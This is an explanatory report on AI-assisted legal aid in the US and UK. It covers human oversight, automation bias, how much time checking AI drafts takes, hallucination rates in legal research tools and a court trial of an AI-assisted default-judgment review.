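# Human control and efficiency in AI-assisted legal aid

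## What does AI do in legal aid, and what does it mean for a person to stay in control?

Legal aid is free or subsidised legal help for people who cannot afford a lawyer. Lawyers, trained advisers and volunteers provide it, and much of their work concerns eviction, debt, welfare benefits and domestic violence. In the past few years, many of them have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort requests for help, look up the law, draft letters and answer questions from the public. Usually a person checks the software's output as a safeguard, but this takes time, which is scarce in legal aid.

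The Legal Services Corporation, the largest funder of civil legal aid in the United States, surveyed more than 5,000 adults in 2021 for *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022), the best-known measure of the shortage. It found that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that affect them substantially. They sought legal help for only a quarter of those problems, so most of the 92% never reaches a legal aid office. Offices that the Corporation funds turned away 49% of the requests they received from eligible people because they lacked resources. Software that makes advisers faster could reduce the share of requests turned away, but it does little for people who never ask for help, which is one reason for the interest in chatbots that anyone can use.

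The shortage has not eased since. In April 2026, according to Law360's *LSC Seeks $2.14B As White House Pushes To Slash Funding*, the Corporation estimated that roughly 1.8 million eligible people are turned away each year. Tenants and consumers have a lawyer in fewer than 5% of cases, while the opposing landlords and debt collectors have one in most. The Corporation asked Congress for $2.14 billion for 2027, about four times its current $540 million, and the White House proposed closing the Corporation.

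### What the software is

In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant (2026) counted 45 AI tools in or next to the United Kingdom's justice system. At least 28 use a large language model (LLM), software trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a request. It builds the reply a small piece at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the words so far. This procedure does not include looking anything up. In a legal argument, a likely continuation is often a citation, and the model can produce one whether or not the case exists. A fluent statement like this that is false or has no source is called a hallucination.

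Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy for hallucination. The developer picks a collection of documents, such as a housing charity's guidance and the relevant statutes. For each question, the system searches the collection for the most closely matching passages and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. This helps, but the search can return an outdated passage, and the model can misstate what a passage says. Sargeant treats hallucination as a structural feature of LLMs, which RAG makes less common but cannot eliminate.

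*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, cites tests in which general-purpose models answered between 58% and 82% of case-law questions wrongly, while commercial legal research products gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33%. Those tests used models and products from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the tools on sale now. The gap between the two ranges is more informative, since the commercial products search legal databases before they answer.

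### One tenant's case

Suppose a tenant two months behind on her rent finds an eviction notice on her door one evening. The legal aid office has closed, so she opens the chatbot on its website. One British chatbot of this kind, Housing Helper, from the social enterprise Change Please, uses an LLM with RAG to answer housing questions from approved sources, draft letters and point people to services. Sargeant reports that a randomised trial of it is under way, with results due in spring 2027. The tenant is normally the only person who reads such a chatbot's reply before she acts on it. Staff can review the conversations later, but she may have missed a deadline by then.

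What a legal aid chatbot may tell a tenant depends on the distinction between legal information and legal advice. Legal information states the law in general, for example that a landlord must give written notice before going to court. Legal advice applies the law to one person's facts, for example that a tenant has a defence because her notice gave her too few days. Many jurisdictions allow only lawyers to give advice. It is harder to limit a chatbot to information than a printed leaflet, because the tenant types in her own facts and the natural reply is about her case.

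The next morning she calls the office, and a person or a program has to triage her case, which means sorting it by legal problem, urgency and eligibility. Legal Aid of North Carolina has about 200 attorneys for the 300,000 people who seek its help each year, and in 2025 it was testing an AI voice agent for the first intake call, according to Everlaw's *The AI Advantage* (2025). An intake worker could check each decision the software makes, or a supervisor could check a sample. Wrong refusals are harder to find than wrong acceptances, which a caseworker will notice, because the people refused just go away.

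If the office takes her case, an adviser looks up the law on her kind of tenancy. Citizens Advice, a network of British advice charities, has given advisers in six offices a RAG assistant called Caddy and plans to extend it nationally. Caddy's answers reach the client only through a trained adviser, who can open the source to check whether it supports the answer. The adviser might then have an LLM draft a letter to the landlord, and can read and correct the draft before sending it. If the tenant had used Housing Helper to write that letter at home, nobody at the office would have seen it.

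The last step is the court filing, where court rules can specify who must check the text. New York's court system adopted a policy in March 2026 with a model rule that individual judges may apply. Under that rule, anyone who signs a filing prepared with AI certifies that they have carefully reviewed it and that it contains no invented cases. The rule also covers people without a lawyer, so if the office had turned our tenant away, she would have had to do the final check on her own AI-written defence. Williams found no research on whether people in her position can judge such text. UK cases give some reason to doubt that they can. Sargeant notes that 64 cases of poor LLM use in court had been recorded there by May 2026, 37 of them from people representing themselves.

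The training of the person checking the software's work varies widely across these five stages, and is lowest where the software deals directly with the public. For this reason, the New York State Bar Association's *New Guidelines for Using AI To Aid Civil Legal Service Organizations* recommends starting with internal tasks such as research, drafting and administration, and adding tools for clients later. Some offices are even more cautious. The Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California, has used AI to train new staff and write internal guides, where a colleague could catch a mistake before it reaches a client.

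### When a person is in control

Human oversight is any arrangement by which a person can check, change or stop what an AI system does. Almost any office can meet this definition. Of the 45 British tools, 17 have developers who describe a person reviewing the output, 10 have developers who describe no such review, and the other 18 are unclear. Sargeant warns that even the 17 descriptions are only statements about design and do not show that anyone reviews the output in practice. She found no evaluation of a tool in use in the UK that examined whether the oversight works.

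A person can review every AI-drafted letter without having control over any of them. For example, a volunteer who has never studied housing law might have to approve forty letters before the office closes. She doesn't see the tenancy agreements, and she may not hold a letter back without asking a manager who has gone home.

The office would have to change most of this to put her in control. She would need to know enough about housing law and how the tool tends to behave to recognise a bad letter. She would need time to read each letter alongside the agreement and the notice, and the authority to rewrite or stop it. She or a supervisor would also have to answer for the letter if it led to a tenant losing her home. Meaningful human control is oversight by a person with this knowledge, time, information, authority and answerability. Answerability alone gives the office someone to blame but does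 not make its clients safer.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it an influential definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The second, tracing, requires that an outcome can be followed back to at least one person who designed or used the system, understands what it can do, and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The list for the volunteer's office puts these conditions into practical terms. Tracing requires at least one person to have the knowledge and answerability on the list, while time, information and authority allow a reviewer's reasons to change the result.

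Tracking also explains how an office could approve every output and still lose control. Suppose the office wants to put families who are about to lose their homes first, but its software ranks requests by how quickly similar cases closed in the past. A worker who confirms the rankings one by one may see nothing wrong with any of them, even if the queue as a whole no longer puts those families first. The two conditions do not require a person to approve every output, though. Designers who make a chatbot pass every question about a court deadline to a member of staff have exercised some control in advance, provided that the handover works and somebody is responsible for it.

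The tenant has a claim to control as well. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their own rules, the client decides the objectives of the case and whether to settle, and the lawyer consults her about the means. The tenant may want to keep the flat, or she may want six weeks to move out and no eviction on her record. A drafting tool given only the notice and the rent account will probably write for whichever aim is more common in letters of that type. An adviser who checks the law in the draft could then approve a letter that is legally sound but seeks the wrong outcome. The adviser has to ask the tenant what she wants, because even a careful reading of the draft won't reveal the mistake.

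### Accepting what is right and catching what is wrong

A reviewer can fail by trusting bad output or by distrusting good output. Researchers who study how people work with machines call it "appropriate reliance" when a person avoids both mistakes. Williams points out that this can be measured for a given tool and task by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

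An invented example shows why one rate is not enough. Of 100 draft letters, 90 are sound and 10 contain a serious mistake. An adviser who approves everything catches none of the mistakes, yet 90% of the letters she sends are correct, which may look good in a report to a funder. A second adviser who rewrites every letter may catch all 10 mistakes, but he accepts none of the sound drafts and saves no time. A third accepts 81 of the 90 sound letters (90%) and catches 7 of the 10 bad ones (70%). She spends time on nine drafts that needed no work, and three tenants get a bad letter. Whether that is good enough depends on what the mistakes in those three letters were.

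Williams writes that existing studies count how often legal AI tools fail, but do not rate how serious the failures are or measure how likely someone is to catch them. New York's rules nonetheless treat careful review as sufficient protection.

One reason to doubt that human review is sufficient is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, which affects experienced professionals as well as beginners. LLMs may cause more of this bias than most machines because their prose is confident and tidy even when the content is wrong. A lawyer reviewing it doesn't get the warning that a trainee's muddled draft would give.

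The type of mistake matters too. An error of commission is something wrong in the output. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned lawyers who had cited fictitious decisions. A reader can find mistakes like this by checking a legal database to see whether the cited cases exist. An error of omission is something missing from the output. The defence drafted for our tenant might cite only real cases, describe them correctly, and never mention that the landlord's notice was invalid. A New York judge whom Williams cites saw AI-generated filings that ignored appellate decisions binding on the court.

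Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot reveal omissions, even in principle, and that the only way to find them is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. The first claim seems right, but the second is too strong for routine cases. An experienced housing lawyer knows the handful of defences that come up in most evictions, and she can check for them in a few minutes using the notice and the tenancy agreement, without researching the case afresh. But she is then relying on her own knowledge and the client's papers, which are not in the draft and which the volunteer with forty letters does not have.

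### How many legal aid workers use AI

In a May 2025 survey of 112 legal aid professionals, 74% said they used AI, including 28% who used it only occasionally, as a need arose. About 40% used it at least weekly. Everlaw, which sells software for handling evidence in lawsuits, ran the survey with a national legal aid association and two other partners. The 74% is widely cited as the share of legal aid organisations that use AI, and as twice the rate of the legal profession. Press coverage, including Law360's *Most Legal Aid Groups Are Using AI Tools In Their Work*, also presented it as a share of organisations. But it is a share of individuals, because Everlaw's questionnaire, *Legal aid professionals*, asked how often "you, personally" use AI.

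The respondents were volunteers, and Everlaw gave the legal aid association $10 for each of the first 100 replies. Joanne Sprague of Everlaw said on Talk Justice (2025), the Legal Services Corporation's podcast, that she did not want to overstate the survey as a representative study. The comparison with other lawyers is even weaker. Everlaw compared the 74% with 37% in a separate survey of 299 legal professionals, but that survey counted active use of generative AI, which produces text or images, while legal aid workers answered about any kind of AI.

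Newer figures cover lawyers in general. The State Bar of Texas, which sells no AI, sent its 2026 survey to a random sample of 30,000 attorneys. Legal Newsline reported in *Survey* that 62% of those who replied used AI, up from 30% in 2024. Only 1,553 replied, about 5%, so AI enthusiasts may be over-represented here too. Even so, if legal aid ever used AI at twice the rate of lawyers in general, it probably no longer does.

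For human control, the gap between individual and organisational use matters more than the headline rate. Angela Tripp, who works on technology at the Legal Services Corporation, said on the same podcast that people who signed up for its AI training groups in early 2025 reported fairly high personal use but fairly little adoption by their organisations. Much of the AI use in legal aid at that time was therefore probably individual workers using chatbots on their own. Each worker decided whether to check the results, and the office may not have known there was anything to check. Few lawyers have been trained for this task. In a survey of the wider profession, which LawSites covered in *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), 54% of respondents said their firm offered no training in responsible AI use and had no plans to, while 11% said training was mandatory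 for all staff.

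## How much time does AI save once checking is counted?

AI saves an adviser time only if writing the request, checking the result and redoing bad drafts take less time than doing the work by hand. The best-known study of AI in legal aid relied on participants' reports of their own productivity and did not time these steps.

### What legal aid workers reported

In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) report what they believe is the first field study of lawyers using generative AI. They published a draft in March 2024, so the tools they studied are now several generations old. They first surveyed 202 legal aid professionals, then gave 91 people free access to paid tools for one to two months. Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* lists these tools as OpenAI's GPT-4, the legal assistant CoCounsel and the document automation tool Gavel. Participants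 could also use the free chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

At the end of the pilot, 90% of participants said they were more productive, but only a quarter reported a medium or high increase, so most of the reported gains were small. Participants still worried about bias and hallucinations, yet 75% intended to keep using the tools, which Chien told Law360 she found striking.

Everyone in the pilot received the AI tools. Chien calls the study a randomised controlled trial, but she and Kim randomised only the support. A randomly chosen group got "concierge" help, which included training, office hours, individual assistance and examples of how colleagues were using the tools. In that group 88% reported positive effects, compared with 62% of those who had the tools alone. This is fairly good evidence that support improves people's experience of AI, but it can't show how much time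 AI saves, because no group worked without AI. The ratings may also overstate the benefit of support, since people who have had weeks of personal help from researchers may be inclined to judge the tools kindly.

Bréyon Austin, who manages volunteer lawyers at a civil rights organisation in San Francisco, described her part in the pilot on Legal Talk Network's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* (2024). At her organisation's free drop-in clinic, a volunteer has about an hour with each client and spends much of it hearing why the client has come. Looking up local rules could take another 20 minutes or more. With AI the results were almost instantaneous, and volunteers could spend longer talking to the client. Austin considered it crucial that Kim had trained the team and worked beside them in the clinic. She also tells volunteers to check the results, so the time saved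 depends on how long checking takes. If a volunteer replaces a 20-minute search with 15 minutes of confirming the ordinances that the tool found, the client gets five extra minutes of conversation.

The participants limited the time they spent checking mainly by choosing suitable tasks. They used AI to summarise documents, begin or confirm research, write first drafts, and simplify legal language. Chien said on the podcast that many legal aid attorneys have no time to double-check everything, and that AI saves time where precision matters less. The 90% figure therefore comes from legal aid work that suited AI. It is a poor guide to research for a court filing, where somebody has to check every citation.

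One of the more promising examples from the pilot involved little repeated checking. A program director at Legal Aid of North Carolina used Gavel to turn a power of attorney template into a form that volunteer attorneys could fill in. Somebody has to check a form like this carefully before its first use and again when the law changes, but volunteers only have to check the client's details each time they use it. When a language model writes a new letter for each client, somebody has to check every letter in full.

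Chien and Kim also found that, before the pilot, women were a third as likely as men to be using AI. Half of the women were unsure about using it or had no plans to, compared with 28% of men. By the end, the results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. Most legal aid lawyers are women, so an office that leaves AI to whoever is keen may benefit less than the pilot's participants did.

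Later surveys have added more opinions but few measurements. LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) reports that 88% of respondents to Everlaw's 2025 survey believed AI could help close the justice gap, and 34% thought it could help "to a great extent". Citizens Advice has time figures for its assistant Caddy, but Sargeant found that UK evaluations generally rely on staff estimates of the time they saved and on their satisfaction with the output. None of the UK studies she reviewed examined how AI affected the people whose cases it had helped to sort, advise on or decide. It is therefore unknown whether clients' problems are resolved sooner when advisers say they save time.

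### What timed trials found

Most of the evidence from controlled trials comes from law students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 of them legal drafting assignments and compared their work with and without GPT-4. They concluded that AI brought "large and consistent increases in speed" (quoted in Legal Futures, *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*). *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding little or no change in the quality of the work.

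A trial like this is better evidence than a survey, because the time for an assignment includes any checking the student did. But students probably check less than a lawyer should, because they have no client who could lose a home and no judge who could sanction them for an invented case. Average marks can also hide a rare but serious mistake. A fictitious citation that could lose a client's case in a real filing might take only a few marks off an otherwise good memo.

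Schwarcz and colleagues tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). Some students used o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Others used Vincent AI, a legal research product built on RAG, and a third group worked without AI. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by roughly 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. The gains were especially large when students wrote persuasive letters or analysed complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit.

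These percentages include gains in quality as well as speed, so the time saved was smaller than they suggest. Doubling productivity would halve the time for a task if quality stayed the same, but in this trial quality also rose. The tools also left different amounts of checking to do. Students' work with o1-preview contained some hallucinations, while students using Vincent AI produced about as many as those without AI. A supervisor would have had to spend some of the time saved with o1-preview finding the false statements.

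Reading tasks gave a more mixed result. In a 2024 experiment that Worledge and colleagues describe, Nielsen and others gave 206 law students legal complaints to read, with either AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. A likely explanation is that a highlighted sentence comes from the complaint itself, whereas a careful reader has to check a summary against the complaint.

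That result seems to conflict with Chien and Kim's pilot, where summarising documents was one of the tasks participants favoured. The legal aid workers may really have saved time because their documents were much longer than the students'. They may also have trusted the summaries without checking the originals, and self-reported productivity doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

In a 2026 trial by Worledge and colleagues, 66 law students checked debt cases 25.9% faster with an assistant that quoted the court papers. A 2025 study by Tan and others found large time savings in checking compliance with dataset licences, but it involved only four lawyers and did not measure how much their accuracy changed. None of these trials took place in a legal aid office. They make it likely that AI can speed up some legal aid work, but they can't show how many more clients an office's staff could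 see.

### When checking cancels the gain

Some workplaces have benefited much less. At Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, checking AI-written witness statements in 2025 took up the time the software had saved. Witness statements are hard to check quickly because they have to match what the witness said, and nothing in a fluent draft shows where it departs from the interview.

Staff at the UK Department for Business and Trade reported that Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into office software, saved them time, but the department's 2025 evaluation did not find that the savings had raised measured productivity. Checking is only one possible reason. Staff may have overestimated the savings, or spent the few minutes they gained at a time on work that wasn't measured.

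*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that legal work in general has this problem. Any gain in efficiency from AI brings a "correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output, so the net value to the lawyer is often negligible. Yuvaraj thinks that enthusiasts overestimate the value of AI because they underestimate how much work checking takes. Skipping the check can cost more than doing it. In the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he points to the consulting firm Deloitte, which had to refund part of its fee to the Australian government over a report with mistakes that were allegedly AI-generated.

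Yuvaraj presents this as a hypothesis, and critics have objected that he has no new data to support it. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal site, adds that firms adopt AI to save time on parts of a case. A lawyer who can't trust a tool with legal research may still use it to put a client's papers in date order. Yuvaraj allows for some of this. As Law Journal Newsletters (2026) put it, checking takes little work for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work.

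The weak point is the word "correspondingly", because the time an adviser needs to check a letter depends on what it contains and how much harm a mistake would do, not on how fast it was drafted. A letter that cites two statutes takes as long to check whether the software wrote it in ten seconds or ten minutes. An adviser who produces three times as many drafts has three times as much checking to do, but she also finishes three times as many letters, provided she has time for all the checks.

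Checking takes as long as the work itself for some tasks but not for others. Suppose an adviser needs a court decision holding that a landlord who accepts rent after serving notice gives up the right to evict. Finding one might take her an hour. If the software suggests a case, she can look it up, read the relevant pages and see whether later courts have overruled it, perhaps in fifteen minutes. If the case does not exist, she loses only the few minutes it takes to find that out.

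A summary of a 300-page benefits file is much harder to check. The adviser could use page references to confirm each statement, but not to find out whether the summary left out a medical report on page 212. For that, she would have to read the file, which she was hoping to avoid. Williams makes the same point about omissions in general. The paradox is therefore strongest where the main danger is an omission, and weakest where the adviser can compare each statement with a source.

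Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. An office could test a tool thoroughly on one kind of letter and then check each new letter more lightly. But Williams finds that the evidence lawyers would need to do this does not yet exist for legal AI, and that New York's guidance leaves legal aid programmes to track their own error rates. The office would then have to subtract the hours it spent on testing from the time the tool saves.

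### Working out the saving for one letter

The argument is easier to settle for a particular task than for legal work as a whole. An office can estimate its average saving per document with this formula:

**Net saving = time without AI − (prompting + checking + share of drafts redone × time without AI)**

Prompting includes gathering and typing in the client's details. The last term covers drafts so poor that the adviser discards them and writes the document herself.

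Suppose an adviser takes 60 minutes to write a letter to a landlord by hand (the numbers here are hypothetical and do not come from any study). With AI, she spends 10 minutes on the prompt and 20 on checking, and she has to redo 20% of the drafts by hand. Redoing them adds an average of 12 minutes per letter (20% of 60), so the average letter takes 42 minutes, which saves 18.

The 18-minute saving is an average. Four letters out of five take 30 minutes and save 30, but the fifth takes 90 minutes and loses 30, because the adviser prompts, checks, gives up and starts again. This may explain some of the disagreement about AI among colleagues who use the same tool, since someone who remembers the four good letters will report a large saving, while someone who has just had the fifth will say that it wastes her time.

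If checking takes 40 minutes instead of 20, the average letter takes 62 minutes and the office loses 2 minutes per letter. It breaks even at 38 minutes of checking. Yuvaraj's paradox would hold for this letter if a responsible adviser needed at least 38 minutes to check the draft, for instance because she had to reread the tenancy agreement and all the correspondence with the landlord. If she already knew the case and only had to compare the draft with a notice, the paradox would not hold. The saving also disappears if checking takes 20 minutes but she has to redo at least half of the drafts.

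The formula is seriously flawed when used alone because it rewards careless checking. An adviser who approves every draft unread spends no time checking or redoing letters, so by the formula she saves 50 minutes a letter, compared with 18 for her careful colleague. Her mistakes take up time later, if anyone discovers them. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one letter in 50 goes out with a mistake that takes ten hours to put right. That adds 12 minutes to the average letter and would cut the careful adviser's saving to 6 minutes. The careless adviser would probably send more such letters. Staff time also doesn't measure the mistake's effect on the tenant. An office therefore needs to know how many bad drafts its reviewers catch before it can trust its figure for time saved.

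The time without AI can be hard to estimate too. Stanford Justice Innovation, a law school programme, has worked on letters for the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino that ask landlords to accommodate disabled tenants. An attorney has to gather the details of the disability and the request, explain the legal basis, and write something polite but firm. Because attorneys have heavy caseloads, the letters are sometimes late or clients have to write their own, with mixed results. If no attorney would have written a letter, the office's time without AI is zero, so the formula shows a loss of staff time however good the software is, even though the client has gained a letter from a lawyer. Such an office would do better to count how many sound letters it can send per hour of staff time. At 42 minutes each, an adviser can finish ten letters in a seven-hour day, compared with seven by hand.

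The time saved on individual letters also has to offset the time spent on the tool itself. Someone has to build or adapt the tool, update the source documents when the law changes, test the system again after the supplier replaces the model, and train new staff. Stanford Justice Innovation (2026) had five student teams work with three legal aid groups from January to June on narrowly defined tools for scaling up services. By summer 2026, none was ready for wide release.

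Suppose, again for illustration, that upkeep takes 200 hours a year. At 18 minutes saved per letter, the office needs about 670 letters a year to break even, or roughly 13 a week. An office that sends only five a week would save 78 hours on the letters and spend 200 on upkeep, leaving it 122 hours worse off. If ten offices with the same law and the same kind of letter shared the upkeep equally, each would need about 67 letters a year to break even. Sharing would not let an office break even if it loses two minutes on every letter, since each additional letter would add to the loss.

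## Do human reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

In the trial most like the checking a legal aid worker does, law students caught more than half of the software's mistakes, but they also overruled it on points where it was right. The number of mistakes that reach a client depends on how often the software is wrong, how often reviewers catch its mistakes, and how often they overrule it when it is right.

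### How often legal tools are wrong

The range of 17% to 33% for commercial research products, quoted at the start, comes from Magesh and colleagues' *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They put 202 legal questions to three products and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also refused, missed the point or gave no source on more than 60% of the questions, so fewer than one in four of its answers were both complete and accurate. Thomson Reuters, which sells Westlaw, disputed the results and, as Sargeant notes, put the accuracy of its Westlaw product at roughly 90%, against 42% in the test.

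Newer products from the same companies still did badly on a different task. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI answered yes to 596 questions for which the answer key had "no", typically citing statutes that did not settle the question. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions in the key. A lawyer can correct Westlaw AI's wrong answers by reading the statutes it cites, but when Lexis+ AI misses a provision, she has no citation to check.

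Some of the researchers had helped to build a rival tool, STARA, which scored 83%. When they found gaps in the answer key, they corrected only STARA's score, which rose to 92%. They also had to fit each question into 300 characters for Westlaw AI. The commercial products' low scores are therefore a reason for caution about one kind of task, and the comparison with STARA is less reliable.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set a tougher test for general-purpose models with search tools. It gave 13 models, released between February and June 2026, 413 research questions written by practising American attorneys. An answer passed only if it contained every element the attorneys thought necessary and its citations were valid. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, and the weakest on 12.6%.

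Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.4% with partial credit, so the usual failure was a mostly correct answer that lacked something necessary, such as a controlling statute. Family law, a large part of legal aid work, had the lowest pass rate, at 14.9% on average and 24.4% for the best model. The test had no separate category for housing or debt.

These results can't all be measured on the same scale. An accurate answer that leaves out an exception may not count as a hallucination, but it fails Drozdov and colleagues' test. An office can't tell from any of these figures how often its own tool will get a letter to a landlord wrong.

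Newer models do not always hallucinate less. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT, the version a person without a lawyer is likely to use. The newer models often hallucinated more than the older ones.

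A reviewer cannot rely on a tool's stated confidence to find its wrong answers. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law and counted the wrong answers given with high confidence. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI, which rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. Meta AI frequently applied rules that a later amendment had replaced. An adviser who learned the law before the amendment could easily agree with those answers.

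### The Los Angeles court trial

When someone sued for a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour made without hearing the other side. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Often, only the check by court staff can prevent a defective claim from leading to a deduction from someone's wages. The court's staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each, in which they must verify more than a dozen requirements.

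Worledge and colleagues first audited that human check. Trained law students reviewed 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys unpaid debts. Three students assessed each case independently, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. The review found that 4% of the cases had a defect that should have stopped the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue on. In 10%, the company should have received less money, and 32% contained errors that it should have had to correct first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although six had a defect serious enough to stop the judgment.

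The team then built an assistant around OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The files average 55 pages, many of them scanned, so the software first converts them into text. For each requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages that match best, and GPT-4.1 copies out the relevant passages and tables. An ordinary text-matching program looks for each passage in the original file, replaces it with the exact wording found there, and discards any passage it cannot find. After this check, GPT-4.1 recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and adds a short explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer can open the page and see the passage highlighted.

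This order of work should keep invented quotations out of the evidence, but the search may still miss the relevant page, and the model may still misread a genuine passage.

For the trial, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training designed by the researchers and a court attorney who specialises in these cases. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and decided whether the papers met seven requirements. The table shows how often the students alone, the assistant alone and the two together were right.

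| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
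| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

With the tool, students' accuracy rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points per requirement, and the time they spent on each fell by 25.9%, or about 13 seconds. Over seven requirements, that saves about a minute and a half per case. The gains were largest where a student would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. For example, students with the tool made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt. The tool's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers altered the defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender.

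The tool's accuracy on its own, shown in the middle column, makes the result harder to interpret. Averaged over the seven rows, the students alone were right about 88% of the time, the tool alone 93%, and the students with the tool 94%. If the students had accepted every recommendation without reading it, they would have gained about four of the five points they gained with the tool. Worledge and colleagues did not show that the students' small advantage over the tool alone was statistically significant.

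The students did read the recommendations, though, and caught most of the wrong ones. They also followed some wrong recommendations on points that students without the tool had judged correctly. This is the most damaging form of automation bias, because the tool causes a mistake the person would not have made alone. It affected only a few cases per requirement but appeared across the requirements, even though the students could open the evidence with one click.

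On the last requirement in the table, students using the tool were less accurate than the tool alone (91% against 93%). But accuracy is a poor summary here. Students spotted 11 of the 18 requests that asked for more than the complaint allowed without the tool, and 17 with it. They also rejected more requests that met the requirement, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. This change is probably good for the debtor, since a wrong rejection makes the company explain its figures, while a wrong acceptance costs the debtor money. But Worledge and colleagues warn that the improvement comes from one or two cases, which several students must have reviewed.

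The results were less encouraging for defects in the chain of ownership, where students missed half whether or not they used the tool. These defects matter because a company that cannot show it owns a debt should not get a judgment for it. There were only six, too few to support a firm conclusion, but following a debt through several sales takes more reasoning than finding a date.

The study has several limits, including the small number of defects. The students were new to the work, whereas court staff often have months of experience. The students also had a checklist, which may have helped both groups. The analysis covers 408 reviews, 204 in each group, which is about half of the 792 that 66 students with 12 cases each would produce. The paper does not explain the difference.

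Students also had ten minutes, compared with four at the court. With less time, students without the tool would probably have missed more defects, which would make the tool look better. But students with the tool would have had less time to open the sources and might have accepted more of its mistakes. The session lasted four hours, so it cannot show what happens after months of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court.

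### When a person and a tool do worse together

The Los Angeles students did somewhat better than research on other tasks would have predicted. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

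A person who knows less than the tool struggles to tell which of its answers to reject. A 2025 study by Choi and Schwarcz, which Sargeant summarises, found a similar problem among law students taking exams with GPT-4. The weakest students gained about 45 percentile points and the strongest lost about 20. GPT-4 alone, with carefully prepared prompts, scored higher than the students using it. In a legal aid office, a new volunteer may gain most from a good draft but be least able to spot a bad one, while an experienced adviser may do worse with the draft than without it.

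These two studies don't justify sending the office's drafts out unread. The tools they tested were good at answering exam questions and checking debt papers against a fixed list. A housing lawyer has much more to add in open-ended legal research, where even the best model gave a complete answer less than half the time.

Experiments with judges offer only limited evidence on whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge set bail with and without recommendations from a risk-scoring system, which is simpler software than a language model. The judge rejected the recommendation in 30% of cases, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024), but the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. How often an office's staff overrule the software shows that they are willing to disagree with it, but not whether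 they do so in the right cases.

A much larger experiment gave some of 1,559 Pakistani trial judges an AI assistant. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) estimate in *Courts of Tomorrow* that a district with a typical share of judges who had both the assistant and training resolved 6.3% more cases. The experiment did not count how many of the assistant's errors the judges caught. Appeals fell slightly, but a party appeals a judge's mistake only if they notice it and can afford to appeal. The training moved judges away from asking the assistant open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to verify.

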